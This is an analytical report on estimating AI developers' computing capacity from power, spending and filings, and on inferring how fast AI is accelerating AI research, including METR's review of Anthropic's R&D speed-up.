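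Company disclosures connect the chips to a developer. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centers, and SpaceX and Anthropic have had to describe their computing in securities filings. These documents are the most direct evidence available, but outsiders often have to guess what a company's figures include.

### One unit for different chips

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them would be misleading. The H100-equivalent is a unit that compares each chip's rated speed with that of an H100, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

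Growth in AI hardware can look different depending on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was about 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice as much computing power, or 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.

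### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to turn the last of these into chips:

1. **Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts measures.** It could be the power for the computing equipment alone, called IT power, or the power for the whole facility, including cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power. After allowing for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own figure, it arrives at 1,950 megawatts.
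2. **Work out which chips OpenAI has.** OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, shifted by half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
3. **Divide the power among the chips.** An H100 needs 1,275 watts, counting its share of the server around it, and a GB200 needs 1,833. Other IT equipment adds about 14 percent.
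4. **Convert to H100-equivalents and add up.** The result is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The amount of computing a megawatt supports depends heavily on the mix of chips. By these figures, a megawatt of IT power can run 688 H100s, or 478 GB200s that provide as much computing as about 1,210 H100s. OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025, but its computing roughly quadrupled because so many of the chips it added were from the newer generation.

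Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's cloud spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more because the spending figure covers a whole year, and converting it into the size of a fast-growing fleet on 31 December takes additional assumptions.

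### A figure from a competitor

Anthropic has not published its power capacity. Epoch AI's main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a motive to make its competitor look small and was describing someone else's data centers, so Epoch AI widens the range to 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power ran Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's newest chips. It estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

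Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, about 42 percent of OpenAI's bill. If both companies had paid the same prices, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Chip counts at individual data centers help settle the disagreement. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000 and probably also served Anthropic, bringing the total to about 670,000. Anthropic was also renting large numbers of Google's and Nvidia's chips elsewhere, and a total of 730,000 would leave almost no room for those rented chips. More likely, Anthropic paid less per chip than OpenAI, or most of its growth came late in the year, when it added little to the annual bill.

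The medians and ranges for all five developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer, December 2025 | Median, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
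| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is close to a guess. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has stated how many chips are in its data centers. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly different median for SpaceXAI, 635,000.

These figures are also almost a year old. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. If prices held steady, its capacity should have grown at least as fast as its spending.

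Epoch AI's totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in what they include. Epoch AI counts the computing used when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves out the computing used when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, because Microsoft pays for it. Including or excluding this computing could change either developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. Leaving it out makes more sense for an estimate of research, because a developer may not be able to move those chips to its own experiments.

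### Chips that one company owns and another uses

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of all the AI computing that chipmakers had sold. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had less than a third of Google's total. Meta's laboratory had less than half of what Meta owned.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, H100-equivalents | 4.98 million | 2.31 million |
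| Share installed and running | 69% | 74% |
| Share of running chips for the AI laboratory | 46% | 52% |
| Rented from others | – | 0.09 million |
| Available to the laboratory | 1.58 million | 1.00 million |

(The rows are medians from a simulation, so they do not multiply out exactly.)

The laboratory's share is the least reliable number in each column. Google's finance chief has disclosed that about half of the company's AI computing serves Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic, but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half supports DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with advertising, search, maps and translation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, and it says the process involved "significant guesswork."

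Google's accounts offer a weak check. In 2025 the company reported $16.8 billion in shared expenses that were mainly for AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google's figure includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Google also pays much less than OpenAI for the same amount of computing, since it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI concludes only that DeepMind probably had something like a million H100-equivalents for research.

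Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. It has not disclosed how it divides its chips between this work and its AI laboratory. Industry analysts' estimates cluster around half for each, and Epoch AI uses a range of 33 to 80 percent for the laboratory's share.

A company that announces a group of chips for AI research may not use them all at once. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its most advanced models. The largest training run it disclosed the following year, for a model it never released, used 32,000.

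SpaceX presents a different problem, because it has agreed to rent much of its computing to other AI developers. It now owns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and calls it SpaceXAI. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its two Colossus data centers near Memphis, and an observer with good satellite images could have credited SpaceXAI with all of them. But in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, which left SpaceXAI with at most about 1.1 million. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October, or about another 280,000 H100-equivalents if they are of Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation. That would leave SpaceXAI with about 60 percent of the computing at the two sites if SpaceX installed no more by then. SpaceX is still expanding Colossus 2, however, and Epoch AI expects it to reach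 about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

An observer may also count rented chips twice, once for the company that owns them and again for the company that uses them. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and rents other chips from SpaceX.

### Research, customers and final training runs

A developer uses its chips for research and development and for *inference*, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Outsiders estimate the split mainly from financial figures. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relies on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion in revenue as gross margin. If the other 60 percent all went to inference, inference cost $2.7 billion. Training and inference together would then cost $6.8 billion, the same as Anthropic's reported cloud bill.

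The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, are more reliable because both companies had to publish their accounts before selling shares in January 2026. OpenAI's figures for 2024 are an estimated $5 billion for research, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion.

| Developer and period | Research computing, $ million | Inference, $ million | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
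| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 95% |

The research share tends to be lower for developers with more customers, and OpenAI's fell from about three quarters to half in a single year. An old split between research and serving customers is therefore a poor guide to the present, as Anthropic's 2026 results confirm. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion, but the company's total spending on computing was only $5.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The 2025 rate also gives an inference cost above total computing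 spending for the third quarter, when revenue was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Serving customers must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, but we can't tell from either quarter's totals how much of the computing went to research.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released. Those runs made up 9.6 percent of the research spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never released. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million, or 7 percent of its total cloud spending that year.

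MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product, a video model called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because research spending still includes the cost of developing them. A company that follows others might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works, but three companies are too few to show whether that happens.

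An estimate of an AI developer's research computing can be too low by a factor of four to ten if it is based only on the computing that went into a famous model, or too high by a factor of two if it counts all the developer's chips as research.

### Rated speed and achieved speed

H100-equivalents are based on chips' rated speed, so a fleet's total is its theoretical capacity. Real programs run far below that because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and for the slowest chip in a group to finish. Engineers measure the result as *model FLOP utilization*, the arithmetic a training run needs divided by the arithmetic its chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed.

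Denain and Wu assume that the early, data-heavy stage of training achieves 15 to 35 percent utilization. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ operations and its developer uses chips that can do 989 trillion a second, which is the H100's rating for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The run takes about 8 million chip-hours at 35 percent utilization and about 19 million at 15 percent.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, uses even less of the chips' capacity because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Denain and Wu give a range of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, so outsiders' estimates of this number are very uncertain.

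These percentages apply to a run that is working. Experiments also crash, and chips then sit idle while researchers look for the bug or prepare the next attempt. Denain and Wu expect everyday research to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, where engineers take great care to keep the hardware busy. Final runs that take a tenth of the research budget may therefore do more than a tenth of the arithmetic. Epoch AI's totals for each developer don't account for any of this, because they count available chips whether or not anyone is using them.

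Rated speed can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' rated 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6 times. Each H100-equivalent could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. H100-equivalents compare chips only by arithmetic speed, but memory and connections between chips also affect how fast a model runs. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same rated speed but slower connections, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilization for it.

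This matters for research as well as for customers, because developers now run agents and reinforcement learning internally. A researcher who uses H100-equivalents to compare a developer's computing capacity in two different years may underestimate how much more of that work the developer can do in the later year.

### What a dollar of computing buys

Spending looks like an easy way to estimate a developer's computing, especially now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Epoch AI found that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so its quarterly spending roughly tripled between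 the first quarter and the third.

Anthropic's computing did not triple. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term commitments. Anthropic says these cost "significantly more" than similar computing under its multi-year contracts.

Two deals suggest how large the difference can be. In August 2025 a customer who signed for three years paid about $3.30 an hour for a GB200, or $1.30 per H100-equivalent. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. If these are Blackwells, that comes to about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than three times as much. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which explains part of the gap. Most of it must come from the terms of the deal, including how soon Google wanted the chips.

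At an annual rate, Anthropic's third-quarter spending was close to $40 billion. The table converts that into chips at different prices:

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Chips that $40 billion a year would rent, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| $1.30 for everything | 3.5 million |
| $1.30 for half the spending, $4.50 for the other half | 2.3 million |
| $4.50 for everything | 1.0 million |

The middle row is closest to what Anthropic described, but it is still a rough figure because the company did not publish its prices and the bill covers some things besides chips. If the figure is about right, Anthropic's capacity roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

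Spending misleads even more when a developer builds its own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the same computing capacity per gigawatt as New Carlisle, it would hold about 640,000 H100-equivalents. If the whole upfront cost fell in one year, an analyst who divided each year's spending by a rental price of $1.30 an hour would estimate 3.3 million H100-equivalents during construction and fewer than 80,000 once the site was running. Anthropic has begun to lease data centers through partners who manage the sites for it, so its future accounts may be harder to compare with its past ones.

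Commitments are an even poorer guide to present capacity. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, the company would need more than 22 years to spend that much. Some contracts run for up to 20 years, and Forlini notes that some will start only between 2028 and 2031. Adding them to the chips in use would overstate present capacity, just as counting the centrifuges Libya ordered would overstate how many it had.

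The contracts do affect what Anthropic might do later. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company has to pay for its computing even though its customers can leave at any time. If many of them left, Anthropic could give its researchers chips it had already paid for. Its research compute would then rise while its revenue fell, and its data centers would look the same from above.

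### A developer with one gigawatt

Suppose an imaginary developer has one gigawatt of data centers. An outsider has established from permits and satellite images that the buildings are finished, full of chips and connected to the grid. The developer uses all of them itself and rents nothing from anyone else. Getting from there to research compute takes three more assumptions:

- **Facility power to IT power.** Permits usually cover the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's range for the ratio of total power to IT power is 1.1 to 1.7, which leaves 590 to 910 megawatts for the computers.
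- **IT power to H100-equivalents.** By Epoch AI's figures, a fleet made up entirely of Trainium2 chips provides about 750 per megawatt, and one made up entirely of GB200s about 1,200. A mixed fleet falls in between.
- **Share used for research.** The high end is 60 percent, Anthropic's share in 2025. No developer has published a split for 2026, so the low end of 30 percent is a judgment. It allows for customers having taken a larger part since OpenAI's even split in 2025.

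Each middle value below is the same factor away from the low value as from the high one.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power, megawatts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| IT power, megawatts | 590 | 730 | 910 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power | 750 | 950 | 1,200 |
| Total, H100-equivalents | 440,000 | 690,000 | 1,090,000 |
| Share used for research | 30% | 42% | 60% |
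| Research compute, H100-equivalents | 130,000 | 290,000 | 655,000 |

We can check the total against New Carlisle, which has 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. That is slightly below the middle value of 690,000, as one would expect of a site that uses Trainium2 chips.

The low and high columns assume that every error runs in the same direction. But the three assumptions concern cooling, chip purchases and business decisions, so their errors are probably close to independent. If so, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.6 either way, and research compute is between 180,000 and 465,000 H100-equivalents, with a best guess of 290,000. The split between research and customers is based on spending, so the estimate also assumes that chips cost the same for both kinds of work.

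Learning the exact IT power would narrow the factor only from 1.6 to 1.5, while learning the research share would narrow it to 1.4. Better satellite images would therefore help less than knowing the research share from the company's internal accounts.

If final training runs take 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, they would use an average of 29,000 to 67,000 H100 equivalents over the year. Experiments, data generation and unreleased models would use the other 223,000 to 261,000.

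At their rated 16-bit speed, 290,000 H100s could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. That is 18 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimated xAI used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time of the estimate. At 15 to 35 percent utilization, the chips would do the work of roughly three to six such runs, or fewer if they spent much of the year on reinforcement learning or sat idle after failed experiments.

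## Estimating research speed from research computing

The imaginary developer with one gigawatt of data centers has about 290,000 H100-equivalents for research, which limits how many experiments its researchers can run. Research speed also depends on whether they have good experiments to run, and AI agents now do a growing share of the preparation.

### What research speed means

*Research speed* is how fast a developer's AI research advances, compared either with a stated earlier period or with what the same staff would achieve without AI help. The two comparisons can differ, because a developer that doubles its research staff may advance faster than last year even without any help from AI.

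Of the numbers developers publish that resemble research speed, the easiest to collect is the amount of code their staff write. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warns that code counts are hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and the other half choosing experiments and studying results. If AI makes the coding instant but doesn't speed up the rest, they finish at most twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and his readers considered what this implies in an online discussion of Anthropic's code output. If every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, useful code can't more than double either. A larger increase means that code is replacing some of the other work, or that much of the new code is worth little. For example,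 staff may be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

Benchmark scores measure a model's capability, which grows with bigger training runs as well as better methods. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes tries to separate these sources using nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this reduction is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training data, 5 from better learning algorithms, and 2.5 from tuning the software to the hardware. An outsider who credited the whole reduction to AI research would overstate research's contribution sixfold.

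Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. For example, connecting newly bought chips might lower a developer's utilization from 60 to 40 percent before its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers may call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An outsider who assumed 60 percent utilization throughout has already included that gain, and would count it again by multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5.

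Researchers' own impressions are doubtful evidence of research speed. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Today's agents are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the agents help. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

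### Combining computing and labor

Economists often use the following formula for production from two inputs that can partly replace each other:

**R = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

R is research effort, K is research compute, and L is research labor, including the work of AI agents. All three equal 1 at the start, so a K of 2 means research compute has doubled. The weight *a* sets how much compute matters compared with labor, and a value of 0.5 makes them equally important at the start. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs replace each other fairly easily when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute.

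If ρ = −1 and the number of chips doubles, the bracket becomes 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 = 0.75, and R is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If labor rises tenfold instead, the bracket is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and R is about 1.8.

| ρ | Elasticity | R after doubling K alone | R after tenfold L alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |

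(At ρ = 0 the formula turns into the square root of K × L, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. As ρ becomes very negative, it approaches the bottleneck rule from the valve factory, and increasing one input alone achieves nothing.)

Doubling the chips never doubles research effort in this table, and the effect of doubling them hardly depends on ρ. The last column depends heavily on ρ, and it describes a change that wouldn't show up in a chip count, since K is the same in every row. Agents run on the developer's chips, so a chip can add to either K or L, but an outsider can't see which.

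### Can labor replace experiments?

Nobody has measured ρ well. The most direct attempt is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If computing can easily replace people, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

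The companies did so, and Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58. In their second version, K is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept growing, and companies went on paying it. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

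| Data and method | Elasticity, raw computing | Elasticity, large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so even the first version implies easy replacement only with some ways of pricing computing.

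The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed, so their second estimate "could be badly wrong." The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing that year, though the two sources may define training differently. The data also end before agents did much research. An outsider should therefore treat ρ as unknown and try a range of values.

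Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, has argued that computing need not be a tight limit. He thinks ρ should be above −0.2 if K is raw computing. With a negative ρ and equal weights, unlimited labor on a fixed number of chips can raise research effort to at most 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level. That ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, about 5.7 for −0.4, and 32 for −0.2. If Davidson is right, researchers could speed up a great deal before the number of chips limited them.

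The past decade offers some support for this. Computing grew by orders of magnitude relative to the number of researchers, yet AI companies keep buying chips. If computing and researchers could hardly replace each other, the shortage of researchers should have made additional chips nearly worthless long ago. Davidson finds this argument convincing for raw computing but less so for large experiments. The number of large experiments a developer can run has changed much less, because the largest training runs have grown along with its supply of chips. The past decade is therefore a poor test of what would happen if research labor multiplied while the number of large experiments stayed about the same.

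A thought experiment counts against this second view. If labor and large experiments can't replace each other, a company with OpenAI's chips and a staff who think ten times more slowly would gain nothing from more chips, because it couldn't even use the ones it had. That is hard to believe, since the slow staff could still let the chips search through designs automatically or run every test at full scale. A defender can answer that real researchers ask for more chips, so real companies are not in that position. The exchange makes an elasticity of substitution of exactly zero implausible, but doesn't establish the right value.

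Newer work mostly doesn't settle the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor and deliberately leaves out limits on experiments, citing Whitfill and Wu. Two analyses of Anthropic from November 2026, described below, assume an elasticity of 1 instead of estimating it.

### Waiting, judgment and checking

The formula also leaves out time. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, and researchers design each one from the results of the last. Each takes two weeks to prepare and two weeks to run, so the project takes 40 weeks. Agents that prepare experiments instantly would cut that to 20 weeks, and adding more agents would not cut it further. More chips would speed up the project only if they shortened each run, not if they ran other experiments at the same time.

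People also still make many of the decisions. According to OpenAI's September report, people there set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If a tenth of research time goes to work that only people can do, making the rest instant speeds up research at most tenfold. Running more copies of the same model can't raise that limit, but a more capable model can raise it by taking over some of the remaining tenth.

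Someone also has to check the agents' work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

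Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't necessarily double research speed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person needs one hour to check the agent's work and has to redo the task if the agent failed. With a 46 percent success rate, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.6 hours, not much less than three. At 79 percent, the average drops to 1.6 hours. At 25 percent, it is 3.25 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. People can often rescue a failed attempt, so the real averages are probably lower. But as agents speed up the tasks they are good at, the other tasks take up more of the researchers' time, and OpenAI expects these to become the important bottlenecks.

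### The gigawatt example, continued

Suppose an outsider applied the same method to the imaginary developer a year earlier and got 145,000 H100-equivalents for research, so its research compute has doubled since then. Suppose it had also doubled in each of the previous few years, while the research staff barely grew and research advanced at a steady pace.

Research effort usually has to keep growing to hold the pace steady, because researchers find the easier ideas first. This developer had to double its chips every year to avoid slowing down, so the latest doubling is not evidence of faster research.

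What has changed this year is that the staff use agents, and the outsider doesn't know how much labor the agents add. The table shows research speed relative to the earlier pace:

| Research labor | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three times as much | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ten times as much | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

For the middle entry, chips doubled and labor tripled, so research effort rose to √(2 × 3) = 2.45 times its level a year earlier. In an ordinary year, it rose to √2 = 1.41 times the previous year's level. Dividing 2.45 by 1.41 gives 1.7.

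The developer's research could therefore be moving at anywhere from the old pace to four times that pace, and its data centers would look the same. The higher figures are also somewhat too high, because doubling the effort in a month usually less than doubles the progress. People and agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

Better chip counts would do little to narrow this range. Even if the growth in research compute were as uncertain as its level, a factor of 1.6 in either direction, the answer for ρ = 0 would change by a factor of less than 1.3 either way. Not knowing whether labor stayed flat or rose tenfold changes it by a factor of about 1.8 either way.

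### Similar computing, different results

If computing determined research speed, developers with more chips should generally pull ahead. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's medians, Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing, and Meta's laboratory had 84 percent of Anthropic's. But according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous author's page of short posts, Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Meta never leads in this account, despite having nearly as much computing as Anthropic.

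Part of the explanation is that Anthropic put about 60 percent of its computing spending into research in 2025, and OpenAI about half. If they divided their chips the same way, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for research and OpenAI had 870,000, a smaller gap than in their total chips. Epoch AI's ranges for the two companies overlap, so Anthropic might have had more. Nobody could have predicted from these counts which company would improve faster.

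DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer achieving a lot with little compute. According to its technical report, the final training run for V3, a December 2024 model that came close to the leading American ones, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total research compute. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs that year, though for several models. DeepSeek's engineers were certainly efficient. V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Byrnes estimates that this design usually makes a model about twice as efficient, and that DeepSeek's highly tuned version perhaps gained threefold.

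DeepSeek also started from ideas that other companies had paid to discover. In 2022, for example, DeepMind found that developers were making their models too large for the amount of training data. Byrnes notes that finding this out took many massive training runs. Once DeepMind published the result, competitors could use it without repeating the experiments. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. A follower may therefore advance faster than its chips and staff alone would allow, at least until it catches up.

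### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an outside organization, got an unusually close look at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the review and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

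Most of the published evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures, which are relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

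| Basis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The judgment also applies only to well-specified tasks, which usually have clear answers. Progress on messier work may be slower.

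Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Even the unredacted version might not have settled the question, since much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Wording mattered in an earlier disclosure, Anthropic's public risk report that August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets two as the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*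 (2026) says it is plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold in July. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

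Ajeya Cotra works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI is responsible for a doubling, it must be helping researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Capability grows through bigger training runs and better methods. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. They need to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
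2. Better methods take both labor and experiments. With equal weights and ρ = 0, the increase in labor has to be the square of the increase in speed, so 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close, but such reports have been wrong before.

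The second step depends entirely on ρ. If ρ were −1, unlimited labor could at most double research effort, so a threefold improvement would be impossible without more computing. Either labor replaces experiments more easily than ρ = −1 implies, or Anthropic also gave its researchers a lot more computing.

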